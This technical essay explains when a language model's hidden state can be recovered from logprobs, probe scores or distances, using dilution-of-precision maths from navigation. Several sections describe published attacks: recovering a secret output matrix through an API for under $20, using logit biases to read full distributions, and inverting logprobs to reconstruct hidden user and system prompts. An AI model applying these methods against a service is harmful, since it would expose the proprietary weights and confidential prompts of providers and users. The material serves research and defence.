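Suppose h = (2, 1) and three tokens A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their logits are 2, 1 and 0, and their logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting C's logprob from those of A and B gives 2 and 1, the two coordinates of h.

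If C's vector were (0.5, 0.5), the three token vectors would lie on one line. Moving h to (2 + t, 1 + t) would then raise every logit by t and leave every probability the same, so the model's probabilities could not determine t. For the probabilities to determine h in general, the differences w_v − w₀ must span all d dimensions. The same condition applies to anchors, which must not all lie in one flat subspace.

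The condition is part of what Nielsen and colleagues call diversity, which also requires the model's states to span the space. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) uses a similar count to compare two models with equal outputs. It assumes M + 1 examples that form an invertible matrix, where M is the dimension of the representations. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the condition and proves a weaker form of equivalence between models.

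Large models seem to meet the condition that their logits vary in as many independent directions as the hidden state has dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logits for many random prompts and counted the independent directions. They found 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, the full size of the hidden state in both. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, they found only 757 of 768. All 768 appeared at higher numerical precision, but about a dozen were very weak, and weak directions make a reconstruction of the hidden state sensitive to error.

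If we have only d logprobs, their differences leave a line of candidates for h. But anyone with the whole output matrix can compute Z from h, which gives one more equation. Along the line, the predicted logprob of the reference token follows a curve that bends downwards everywhere, so it can match the observed value at no more than two points. This leaves at most two candidates, as with d distances.

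All this recovers the state after the final normalisation, which removes some information. The usual method in recent models, RMSNorm, divides the state r by its own size:

r/√(‖r‖²/d + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. States that differ only in length come out practically identical. In exact arithmetic, ε leaves a trace of the length, but for ε = 0.00001 and a state whose numbers are around 1, it changes the result by only five parts in a million. The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the d numbers, which removes one more dimension. Pythia-1B's states have 2,048 numbers, but only 2,047 directions can therefore affect the prediction (Xu, 2026, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*).

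Because normalisation sets the state's length, we can also check a recovered state by measuring its length. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this with four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. They converted each model's logprobs back into a normalised state and measured how far its length was from the correct value. The error was several orders of magnitude smaller with the right model's output matrix than with any other model's. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training.

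The recovered vector is the hidden state at only one position, at the end of the last layer. The steps between an earlier layer and the logprobs are nonlinear and mix in information from other positions, so the count of d + 1 doesn't apply to earlier layers.

### When the output matrix is secret

Companies usually keep the output matrix secret. An outsider can still collect d + 1 logprobs and subtract one from the rest to get Ah, where A is an unknown d × d matrix. If A is invertible, Ah contains all the information in h, but in coordinates the outsider doesn't know.

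For some purposes, it is enough to know the hidden state h up to an unknown invertible linear map A. A linear probe on h with weights w gives the same score as a probe on Ah with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw. With enough labelled prompts, probes trained on the transformed states could therefore, in principle, separate them as well as probes trained on the original states. Distances and angles between the original states remain unknown, because A can distort them.

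Outputs alone can never fully determine a model's hidden states. Carlini and colleagues prove this by showing that rotating all the hidden states and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged. Their attack recovers a model's output matrix up to a linear map, and it cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

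In principle, an outsider could reduce the unknown map to a rotation or reflection, which would reveal the angles between normalised states. The output matrix stretches the sphere on which those states lie into an ellipsoid, and an outsider could work out the stretch by fitting an ellipsoid to enough outputs. But Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a state of 4,096 numbers requires about 8.4 million outputs. Collecting that many from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost over $150,000 at September 2025 prices. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of d, the number of entries in the state, and they extrapolate that fitting would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters.

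### Recovering hidden prompts from logprobs

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used this linear relation to recover prompts that a user isn't supposed to see (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, 2025). They proved that after the additive log-ratio transform, which subtracts the last token's logprob from all the others, any d entries of the result are a linear transformation of the final hidden state. Their proof treats the set of probability distributions as a vector space with unusual rules for addition and multiplication, under which softmax is a linear map. The subtraction in the previous section gives the same result more directly.

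The theorem lets an attacker replace the full list of logprobs with a much shorter one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full list has 100,277 entries, and Nazir and colleagues calculate that around 4,600 are enough. This figure relies on an estimate of the model's hidden size by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the number of independent directions levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They suspect that the true size is 4,096, since faulty outputs can only add directions. If so, 4,097 logprobs would be enough.

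An API (the interface through which programs use a model) typically shows the logprobs of only a few top tokens. Some also let users add a bias β to the logits of chosen tokens, which lifts these tokens into the visible list. The bias changes Z as well, but the change cancels if the list also includes the token that was on top without any bias:

log pᵢ = log pᵢ′ − β − log p′_top + log p_top

The primes mark the values with the bias applied. If the API returns five logprobs, each request gives the logprobs of four new tokens, so collecting 4,600 logprobs takes about 1,150 requests.

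Nazir and colleagues call their method PILS. The target model writes a reply to the hidden prompt, and at each step the attacker records logprobs for the same set of tokens and converts them into a vector of length d. A second language model, the inverter, reads the sequence of vectors and guesses the prompt. The researchers trained the inverter on about two million instructions. In practice they used d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some of the first d token vectors in the vocabulary were almost linearly dependent.

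The table gives the percentage of hidden prompts that each method recovered word for word. Only the first kind of prompt resembles the training data.

| Target model | Hidden prompts | Best other method | PILS, one step | PILS, 32 or 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Instructions | 23.4 | 24.3 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Coding requests | 16.9 | 3.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Anthropic's helpful/harmless prompts | 6.6 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
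| Llama 2 | Instructions | 41.0 | 27.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 | Coding requests | 61.5 | 9.1 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 | Anthropic's helpful/harmless prompts | 64.5 | 4.1 | 35.4 |

Logprobs from one step contain the final hidden state up to a linear map, but the inverter recovered only 3.2% of the coding requests to Llama 2 Chat from them. Having the state therefore doesn't guarantee that the inverter can recover the prompt. Logprobs from each further step add the final state at another position, and chat models often paraphrase the prompt as they answer. For Llama 2 without chat training, the best method on the last two kinds of prompt was to ask the model to repeat the text.

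The one-step results also test the theorem. An older method, Logit2Text, uses the logprobs of all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, while one-step PILS uses about 4,200. If these 4,200 contain all the information in the full set, the two methods should perform about equally well. They mostly did. On instructions, Logit2Text recovered 26.6% of the prompts to Llama 2 and PILS recovered 27.0%. For Llama 2 Chat, PILS recovered 24.3% and Logit2Text 17.0%, possibly because PILS's shorter input is easier to learn from.

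PILS worked less well in other settings. It recovered 32.6% of the instructions given to Llama 3 Instruct and 5.1% of the helpful/harmless prompts. It also did poorly on system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. On two collections of these, its token overlap scores (F1, where 100 is perfect) were 38 and 34. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

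An inverter trained on one model also transfers poorly to another. Nazir and colleagues used the tokens that both models share to solve for the state of the first model that would best reproduce the second model's logprobs. The overlap score on instructions was 84 for the original model, Llama 2 7B Chat, but 47 for Llama 2 13B and 38 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Evidently, a state in the first model's coordinates that gives similar probabilities is a poor substitute for the states the inverter was trained on.

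### When only the top token is visible

If a service shows only the most probable token j, we know that j's logit is at least as large as every other logit. Each comparison with another token restricts the state to a half-space, so the state lies where these half-spaces overlap.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the resulting regions as a weighted Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram divides space into cells, each containing the points closest to one centre. In the weighted version, also called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, we subtract a fixed weight from each squared distance before comparing, so some centres have a head start. The cell of token j has

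centre = w_j/2

weight = b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4

where b_j is the token's offset, which is zero in most current models. We can check this by multiplying out the squared distance:

‖h − w_j/2‖² − (b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4) = ‖h‖² − (w_j·h + b_j)

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every token, so the smallest weighted distance belongs to the token with the largest logit.

Very different states can share a cell. In the earlier example with token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), token A is on top whenever the first coordinate is positive and larger than the second, so its cell contains both (2, 1) and (100, −40). For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the top token provides at most 17 bits of information about a state of thousands of numbers. Some cells are empty. If C's vector is (0.5, 0.5) instead, its logit is always the average of A's and B's, so C can never be the only token on top. Finlayson and colleagues (2024)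 note that this happens to any token whose vector lies within the region enclosed by the others.

Ma and Wolfinger also use the cells to label states at earlier layers. They run a state through the remaining layers with attention to all other positions switched off and record the most probable token. They call the result unique because the trained model determines the cells. Each state does have only one label, but infinitely many states share it. The label also depends on the method. For the prompt "The capital of France is", their method first gave the final answer, Paris, around layer 24 or 25 of Phi-2. Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a different prompt, already gave Paris at layer 6.

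Two states that are close together can still lie in different cells, so a reconstruction with a small error may lead to a different predicted token. In ten models, Xu altered the final state only along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much, because the leading tokens differ strongly along these directions. Their effect on the probabilities was larger than that of a random change in only 47% to 68% of the texts, depending on the model. The 50 probes, which capture 1.2% of a state's squared length, could therefore capture much more or much less than 1.2% of what matters for the output.

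An API that shows only the top token can still reveal the whole state if it accepts logit biases. Adding a bias to a token increases its weight in the diagram, which enlarges its cell. At the bias where the token just takes first place, the state lies on the boundary between two cells. That bias equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, which gives one linear equation. Finding it to within a millionth takes 27 requests if the search starts with a range of 0 to 100 and each request halves the range. Repeating the search for 4,096 tokens takes about 110,000 requests and fixes the final state of a model with a hidden size of 4,096, again up to a linear map if the output matrix is secret. Without logit biases, the caller can't move the boundaries, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovered the full outputs from such an API.

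## How does a small error in the readouts become a large error in the state?

Readouts that determine a hidden state exactly can still be almost useless for recovering it, because solving for the state multiplies any error in them. The multiplier, which navigators call the dilution of precision (DOP), depends on the directions in which the readouts measure the state. When a point in a plane is located by its distances from two anchors, the DOP is 1.4 if the anchors lie at right angles as seen from the point, and 41 if they lie two degrees apart. With scores from 4,098 random probes in 4,096 dimensions, the error in each recovered coordinate is typically 64 times the error in a single score.

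### Dilution of precision

The term "dilution of precision" (DOP) began with users of Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, and is now standard in satellite navigation. The National Academies point out that the angular spacing of the known points affects any system that works from pseudoranges. In *Improving Dilution of Precision*, Milbert calculated the DOP for horizontal position across the United States on one day in July 2007. It stayed between 0.6 and 2.7 for receivers that used every satellite more than 5 degrees above the horizon, but reached 26 for those that used only satellites above 15 degrees. Milbert assumed equally accurate signals in both cases, but the satellites above 15 degrees were closer together in the sky.

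To get the formula, suppose the state h moves by a small step δ. Its distance to anchor aᵢ changes by about uᵢ·δ, where

uᵢ = (h − aᵢ)/‖h − aᵢ‖

is the unit vector pointing from the anchor to the state. The score of a linear probe changes by exactly wᵢ·δ. We stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix H, whichever kind of readout they come from. If the readouts contain errors e, the least-squares solution (the state that fits all the readouts best) is off by

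(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀe

If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the covariance matrix of the error in the state is

σ²(HᵀH)⁻¹

Its diagonal holds the expected squared error of each coordinate. Adding up the diagonal (taking the trace) and leaving out σ gives

DOP = √trace((HᵀH)⁻¹)

The error in the state then has a typical length of σ times the DOP, where "typical" means the root mean square (the square root of the average squared length).

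Milbert gives a more general form, (HᵀQ⁻¹H)⁻¹, where Q is the covariance matrix of the readout errors. This form is necessary for logprobs because subtracting a reference token's logprob from all the others puts that token's error into every difference.

A better method of solving the equations won't reduce the error much. *A Tractable Metric for Evaluating Base Station Geometries in Cellular Network Localization* (2015) relates dilution of precision (DOP) to the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate. To reduce the error further, we need more readouts, better-placed ones, or outside knowledge about the state.

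The singular values of H show where the error goes. H stretches steps along d perpendicular directions by factors s₁, …, s_d, and recovering the state divides by these factors:

DOP² = 1/s₁² + … + 1/s_d²

A direction with a singular value of 0.01 multiplies the error by 100. If the singular value is zero, the direction is in the null space and the DOP is infinite. Engineers often quote the condition number instead, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It limits how much the relative error can grow in the worst case, whereas DOP describes the average case. Doubling the length of every probe vector halves the DOP but does not change the condition number, so DOP values are comparable only if the vectors have a standard length. All the probes below have length 1.

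### Two anchors in a plane

Ling, Alexander and Lau (2012), in *On Quantification of Anchor Placement*, work out the case of two anchors whose directions from the unknown point differ by an angle θ. The matrix HᵀH then has trace 2 and determinant sin²θ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the trace of the inverse is the trace divided by the determinant, so

DOP = √2/sin θ

The singular values are √(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ). For angles up to 90 degrees, they give the errors towards the anchors and sideways:

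| Angle between anchors | DOP | Error towards the anchors | Error sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 | 1.0σ | 1.0σ |
| 30° | 2.8 | 0.7σ | 2.7σ |
| 10° | 8.1 | 0.7σ | 8.1σ |
| 2° | 41 | 0.7σ | 41σ |
| 0° | Infinite | 0.7σ | Unlimited |

At two degrees, we know the distance to the anchors very well because we have measured nearly the same distance twice. But the circles around the two anchors are almost parallel where they cross, so a tiny change in either radius moves the crossing point a long way.

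Anchors that are close together and far from the state always turn a small readout error into a large error in the state. Two anchors 1 unit apart, seen side by side from 30 units away, differ in direction by 1.9 degrees, which gives a dilution of precision (DOP) of about 42. The DOP for such a pair is roughly √2 times the distance from the state to the anchors, divided by the gap between them.

A third anchor helps only if it lies in a new direction. For L anchors in a plane, *A Tractable Metric* gives

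DOP = √L/√(sum of sin² of the angle between each pair)

If the first two anchors are two degrees apart, adding a third halfway between them leaves the dilution of precision (DOP) at 41, while adding it at right angles to one of them lowers the DOP to 1.2. According to *A Statistical Characterization of Localization Performance in Wireless Networks* (2017), the DOP for L anchors can't fall below 2/√L even with the best placement, so halving the error takes four times as many anchors.

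We can also calculate how much each readout contributes. Write G for (HᵀH)⁻¹. Removing the readout with row r raises DOP² by

‖Gr‖²/(1 − r·Gr)

*A Privacy-Preserving Localization Scheme with Node Selection in Mobile Networks* (2026) uses this formula to choose anchors, and a lab could use it to decide which probes it can drop.

The method used to solve for the position can also add error. Ling and colleagues simulated a device following a path of 8,190 points through a square with sides of 100, with three anchors and distance errors of 0.3. With anchors in three corners, the average position error was 0.42 when they solved the linear equations that come from subtracting one squared distance from another, and 0.37 when they used gradient descent, which adjusts the position until it fits the measured distances. With the three anchors almost in line near one edge, the average error rose to 4.01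 for the linear method and 0.76 for gradient descent.

### Random probes in thousands of dimensions

For m random probes of length 1 on a state of d numbers, the typical error in each coordinate is about

σ√(d/(m − d − 1))

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves the exact version for probe weights drawn from a normal distribution. The paper is about fitting a model's coefficients to data, but the equations are the same, with coefficients in place of the state and data points in place of probes. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) finds the same behaviour in the limit for many other distributions, provided the weights are independent and have the same variance.

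The middle column below shows the formula's values for d = 4,096. The last column shows σ√(d/m), the lowest error that any arrangement of m unit probes can achieve. This generalises the limit of 2/√L in the plane.

| Probes | Error per coordinate, random directions | Error per coordinate, best directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or 4,097 | No finite expected value | 1.0σ |
| 4,098 | 64σ | 1.0σ |
| 4,196 | 6.4σ | 0.99σ |
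| 5,096 | 2.0σ | 0.90σ |
| 8,192 | 1.0σ | 0.71σ |
| 16,384 | 0.58σ | 0.50σ |

8,192 random probes do about as well as 4,096 probes at right angles to one another. The error in the whole vector is 64 times the error per coordinate, since 64 is the square root of 4,096.

Exactly 4,096 random probes do so badly because the first 4,095 leave one direction that only the last probe measures. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. Recovering the state requires dividing by that component, which multiplies the error by about 64 or more. Sometimes the component is far smaller, and these rare cases make the expected squared error infinite, although any particular set of probes almost surely has a finite DOP. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this in terms of singular values, the smallest of which approach zero when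 the number of measurements is close to the number of dimensions. Each probe beyond 4,096 makes it less likely that some direction is barely measured.

Drawing the probes from some other distribution wouldn't help much. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, measures error by how well the reconstruction predicts the scores of new probes drawn in the same way. For normally distributed probes, the expected squared error has m − d − 1 in the denominator. For any other distribution of independently drawn probes, the error is at least the same expression with m − d + 1 in the denominator. With 100 spare probes, the root-mean-square error is 6.43σ for normally distributed probes and at least 6.37σ for the others. Mourtada also proves that no method beats ordinary least squares in the worst case if the state could be any vector. Probes can do much better only if someone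 designs them as a set, for example by making the vectors orthogonal.

Rounding alone can produce serious errors. Suppose a service reports the cosine similarity between a hidden state and each of 4,196 random anchors, rounded to two decimals. The typical rounding error is about 0.003, which puts each coordinate of the recovered direction off by about 0.019. But the coordinates of a direction in 4,096 dimensions are typically only about 0.016 in size, so guessing zero for every coordinate would be more accurate. With 8,192 anchors, the error falls to about 18% of a coordinate's typical size.

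Nazir and colleagues gave a different reason for their 100 spare logprobs than the drop to 6.4σ: some token vectors are nearly dependent. They switched to randomly chosen tokens at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show what the spare logprobs contributed. Real token vectors aren't uniformly random, so the formula describes their setting only loosely.

### Why real probes point in similar directions

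Trained probes and known hidden states tend to concentrate in a few directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states in a range of language models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They also counted how many directions account for 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages overlapped most.

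| Model | Average cosine between hidden states | Directions holding 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

The two columns describe separate problems. A high average cosine can just mean that all the states share a large common component. Suppose we used 4,096 of them, scaled to length 1, as probe vectors, and every pair had a cosine of exactly ρ. The error per coordinate would be about σ/√(1 − ρ), or 10σ for a cosine of 0.99. The condition number would be 637, but mainly because the probes measure the common component extremely well. Subtracting the average state from every probe vector removes most of this overlap. Distances are less affected because they depend only on the differences h − aᵢ, in which the common component cancels.

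Subtracting the average doesn't help when the states vary mostly along two directions, as they do in Qwen3-8B, where two directions hold 98% of the variance. Ouyang and colleagues show that the linear solution from distances divides the error along each axis by √λ, where λ is the total squared spread of the anchors along that axis. If Qwen3-8B's other 4,094 directions share the remaining 2% equally, anchors taken from its hidden states spread about 317 times as far along each main direction as along each of the others. The error in the recovered state is therefore 317 times larger along the other directions. The states also vary 317 times less along those directions, so the error relative to that variation is about 100,000 times larger.

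Researchers often build a probe from the difference between two average states, which cancels any component the two share. Related concepts can still give similar vectors. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 such probes from AI-written stories about opposites such as honesty and deception, and grouped the vectors into 30 clusters by cosine similarity. *GEMS* (2026) reports cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 between directions for empathy, accountability and minimalism, three ways of handling a public-relations crisis.

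*GEMS* then orthogonalises its vectors, which brings their cosines to practically zero. Orthogonalising probes also gives a better set if we can apply the new probes to the hidden states. If we have only stored scores, orthogonalising can't recover the lost accuracy. For example, if two probes have a cosine of 0.8, the orthogonalised second probe's score, computed from the stored scores, is (y₂ − 0.8y₁)/0.6, and its error is 2.1σ.

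*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the vectors a single layer of Llama adds to the state lie mostly in about 500 to 800 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. Probes built from averages of these vectors would too, so after the first several hundred, each new probe would add little information.

Tokens' input vectors also overlap, with mostly positive cosines between them in almost all models, according to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025). But subtracting a reference token's vector removes any component common to all tokens, so positive cosines alone wouldn't explain the near-dependence that Nazir and colleagues suspected, even in models that use the same vectors for input and output.

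*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can have probe vectors in almost the same direction, even if the model represents concepts as directions. Probes for different features are guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal only when the probe vectors and the vectors that represent the features all have lengths near 1.

### Adding what we know beforehand

With fewer probes than dimensions, part of the state goes unmeasured, and the usual estimate is the shortest state that fits the scores. Adding probes can make this estimate worse. Suppose the state's 4,096 coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each score from a random probe has an error of 0.1. The third column below comes from Belkin and colleagues' formula. The last column shows the best estimate that also uses the known spread of the coordinates.

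| Probes | Share of squared length unmeasured | Error per coordinate, shortest or least-squares state | Error per coordinate, using the known spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3,000 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4,090 | 0.1% | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 4,196 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The shortest state that fits the scores exactly has five times as much error with 4,090 probes as with 3,000, because it also fits the errors in the scores. The state's error falls again as more probes are added, and statisticians call this rise and fall double descent.

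The last column comes from Bayesian statistics. Before any readout, we describe the possible states by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ. If both the states and the errors follow normal distributions, the covariance of the remaining uncertainty is

C = (HᵀH/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹

and the best estimate is

μ + CHᵀ(y − Hμ)/σ²

where y is the list of readouts. To see how the formula treats a single direction, suppose H has singular value s along it and the states vary along it independently, with standard deviation τ. The estimate is a weighted average of the value implied by the readouts and the prior average. The readouts get the weight

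s²τ²/(s²τ² + σ²)

This is close to 1 for a well-measured direction. For an unmeasured direction, s is zero and so is the weight. The estimate is then the prior average, and the uncertainty stays at τ. (If the unmeasured direction tends to vary together with a measured one, Σ records this and the readouts do narrow it down, but only as far as the correlation is right.)

The state is again (x, y, z), with probes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01) and errors of 0.1 in each score. If we know nothing about x in advance, these scores determine z only to within about 14. If past states had an average z of 4, with a standard deviation of 3, the scores get a weight of 4% in the estimate of z, and the uncertainty falls only from 3 to 2.9. If an unusual prompt then drives z to −40, the estimate will typically be about 2, with a stated uncertainty of 2.9.

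An overall accuracy score can hide errors in the reconstructed state. In Qwen3-8B, a reconstruction could get the two main directions right, return the average in every other direction and still account for 98% of the variance at that layer. But the other directions can hold important information. Holmström and colleagues found that the information that identifies a text's language lies largely outside the main directions.

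The acceptable error in the state depends on the purpose. For example, we can tell which of two prompts produced a state as long as the error is small compared with the distance between the two prompts' states.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Random errors shrink when we average repeated readings. Systematic errors, which are the same every time, don't, and DOP leaves them out.

Until 2000, the US government deliberately added a varying error to the civilian GPS signal, and DOP described the resulting position errors well. Milbert found that DOP no longer described position errors well after the added error was removed, because systematic errors from atmospheric delays then outweighed the random noise. Suppose two satellites near opposite horizons appear 15 metres too far away and one overhead appears 5 metres too far away. No sideways movement can explain both low satellites'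 readings, so the receiver treats the 15 metres as clock error. It then subtracts 15 metres from the overhead distance too, which is 10 metres too much, and calculates a position 10 metres too high.

Ignoring low satellites reduces the error from the lower atmosphere but raises the DOP, so improving one kind of error can worsen the other.

An error that is the same in every reading can be harmless, since the receiver absorbs it into the clock correction. An error common to all logprobs also cancels when we subtract a reference token. With distances, however, a shared error can be removed only if the anchors surround the unknown point. *Iterative RNDOP-Optimal Anchor Placement for Beyond Convex Hull ToA-based Localization* (2022) considers targets far outside the group of anchors, where all the distances tend to have the same bias. Adding 1 metre to every distance then looks almost exactly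 like moving the target 1 metre further away.

Probe scores have a systematic error when the weights in H aren't the ones that produced them. Suppose we believe that two probes in a plane have weights (1, 0) and (cos 10°, sin 10°), but the second is really at 11 degrees. If the state is (10, 10), we would calculate (10, 10.8), and repeating the readings wouldn't remove the error. If we believed the second probe was at 90 degrees but it was really at 91, the error would be only 0.2, so nearly parallel probes amplify systematic errors too.

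Such a mix-up could easily happen if a laboratory retrains a probe but keeps the old scores. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted pairs of vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories. With eight stories per side of the contrast, the two vectors had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Yet such a vector typically ranked a story that showed the concept above one that showed its opposite 81% to 93% of the time. When they split their full set of 1,000 stories per side in half, the two halves gave vectors with a cosine above 0.99.

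If we know a concept vector's weights, its score measures the state along that vector exactly, so a poor estimate of the concept does not harm the reconstruction. It does make the score harder to interpret. If the errors in the two eight-story vectors are independent, each vector points nearly 50 degrees away from the direction we would get from unlimited stories, so a high "deception" score may largely reflect something else.

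Spare readouts, meaning those beyond the d needed to determine the state, can expose some systematic errors, because a wrong set of scores may not fit any state. With exactly d independent linear readouts, every possible set of scores fits some state perfectly, so no error is visible. With 100 spare readouts on a state of 4,096 numbers, only about 2% of the squared size of an arbitrary systematic error appears as misfit, and the rest distorts the reconstructed state. With 8,192 readouts in total, about half appears as misfit.

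## When can far fewer readouts than dimensions be enough?

Far fewer readouts than dimensions are enough when we know that the state belongs to a small enough set of possible states. If that set is a finite list, a single exact readout almost always identifies the state. If the possible states form a 23-dimensional surface in a 768-dimensional space, 47 exact readouts separate all of them. Real readouts contain errors, so more are needed, sometimes more than the number of dimensions.

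| What we know beforehand | Exact readouts that are enough | Readouts that also tolerate small errors |
|---|---|---|
| The state is one of N vectors | 1 | A constant times log N |
| The state lies on a surface of k dimensions | 2k + 1 | A constant times k, times a logarithm that depends on the surface's size and curvature |
| The state combines s of n known feature vectors | 2s | A constant times s·log(n/s) |
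| The state moves by fixed rules on a surface of k dimensions | One readout, repeated 2k + 1 times | No general guarantee |

These numbers hold for almost all choices of readouts, though not necessarily for trained probes.

### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the state is one of N distinct vectors. A linear probe with weights w gives two of them, h and h′, the same score only if w·(h − h′) = 0, which means that w lies on a particular hyperplane in the space of weights. The N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so there are only finitely many of these hyperplanes. A randomly drawn w almost surely lies on none of them and so gives every vector a different score.

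In practice, precision sets the limit. If each of m readouts has b bits, together they can produce at most 2ᵐᵇ different lists of values. To give every candidate its own list, we need

mb ≥ log₂ N

A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 16.97 bits if every token is equally likely, so 20 such tokens carry about 339 bits. Twenty-one 16-bit readouts can hold at most 336 bits, so we need at least 22 to tell all 20-token prompts apart, whatever probes we choose. Even 22 may not be enough, because real readouts take some values often and others never.

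The same limit applies to the state itself. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can't be different for every prompt once prompts are longer than 3,862 tokens.

Measurement error reduces the number of useful bits in each readout. Suppose a readout varies with standard deviation τ and has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. It carries at most ½·log₂(1 + τ²/σ²) bits, by Shannon's capacity formula. If σ is a tenth of τ, the limit is about 3.3 bits per readout, so 339 bits require at least 102 readouts.

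Ordinary text carries much less information than random tokens. In 1951, Shannon used people's guesses of the next letter to estimate that each character of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. At roughly four characters per token, this is 2.4 to 5.2 bits per token.

| Prompt of 20 tokens | Bits | Fewest 16-bit readouts | Fewest readouts with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 339 | 22 | 102 |
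| Ordinary English, high estimate | 104 | 7 | 32 |
| Ordinary English, low estimate | 48 | 3 | 15 |

The figures for English are averages over typical text. A password or random tokens still carry about 17 bits per token, so readouts that are barely enough for ordinary English can fail to distinguish an unusual prompt from an ordinary one.

Counting bits also leaves out how far apart two candidates' readouts will be. If we score a million states with one random probe, the two closest scores typically differ by about a trillionth of the range. More probes spread the candidates out. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that random projections roughly preserve all distances among N points if the number of projections is a large enough multiple of log N. The number needed doesn't depend on the original dimension.

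Using a bound from a later proof by Sanjoy Dasgupta and Anupam Gupta, we can calculate that 327 random probes at right angles to one another are enough for a million states. With 99% probability, the squared distance between the readouts of every pair of states is at least half its expected value. In 4,096 dimensions, every distance is then at least about a fifth of its original length. Readout errors do little harm if they are small compared with a fifth of the smallest distance between two candidates. For all 20-token prompts from the vocabulary of 128,256, the same calculation gives about 4,900 probes, which is more than the state's 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee therefore doesn't reduce the number of probes we need unless we can first shorten the list of candidates.

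### Surfaces of few dimensions

States can also vary continuously but in only a few independent ways. For example, one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to specify a point on an irregular loop of wire in a room, so the loop has dimension k = 1. A point's height alone usually fits at least two places on the loop. Two coordinates give the point's position in the loop's shadow on a wall, so the point is ambiguous only where the shadow crosses itself. Three coordinates always determine it.

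A loop in a space of 4,096 dimensions behaves the same way. Two random scores separate almost all of its points, and three separate all of them. In general, 2k + 1 readouts are enough for a set of k dimensions. Hassler Whitney proved this in 1936 for smooth surfaces and generic smooth readouts. In 1981, Ricardo Mañé gave a version for linear readouts that also covers non-smooth sets, such as fractals.

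"Generic" is weaker than it sounds, because a generic set of readouts can have probability zero. Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli closed this gap in 1991 with theorems that hold for almost every choice of readouts. In *Prevalence of Delay Embeddings with a Fixed Observation Function* (2018), Navarrete and Viswanath retell their short argument for linear readouts:

- Take all pairs of states that are at least some distance δ apart. Each state has k degrees of freedom, so a pair has 2k, and it takes about 1/ε²ᵏ small balls of radius ε to cover all the pairs.
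- For any one pair, m random readouts nearly coincide, to within about ε, with a probability proportional to εᵐ.
- Adding this up over all the balls gives a total proportional to εᵐ⁻²ᵏ. If m is greater than 2k, the total goes to zero as ε shrinks, so almost no choice of readouts confuses any of these pairs.
- Repeating the argument for δ = 1, ½, ¼ and so on covers every pair of different states.

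In *A Probabilistic Takens Theorem* (2018), Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak proved that more than k readouts are enough if we may ignore a set of states with probability zero. This is because we can hold the true state fixed and ask only whether some other state has the same readouts. The other state has k degrees of freedom instead of 2k, so the total is proportional to εᵐ⁻ᵏ. Exactly k readouts may be too few. For example, on a circle, where k = 1, a smooth readout goes from its minimum to its maximum along one arc and back along the other, so it takes every value in between at least twice.

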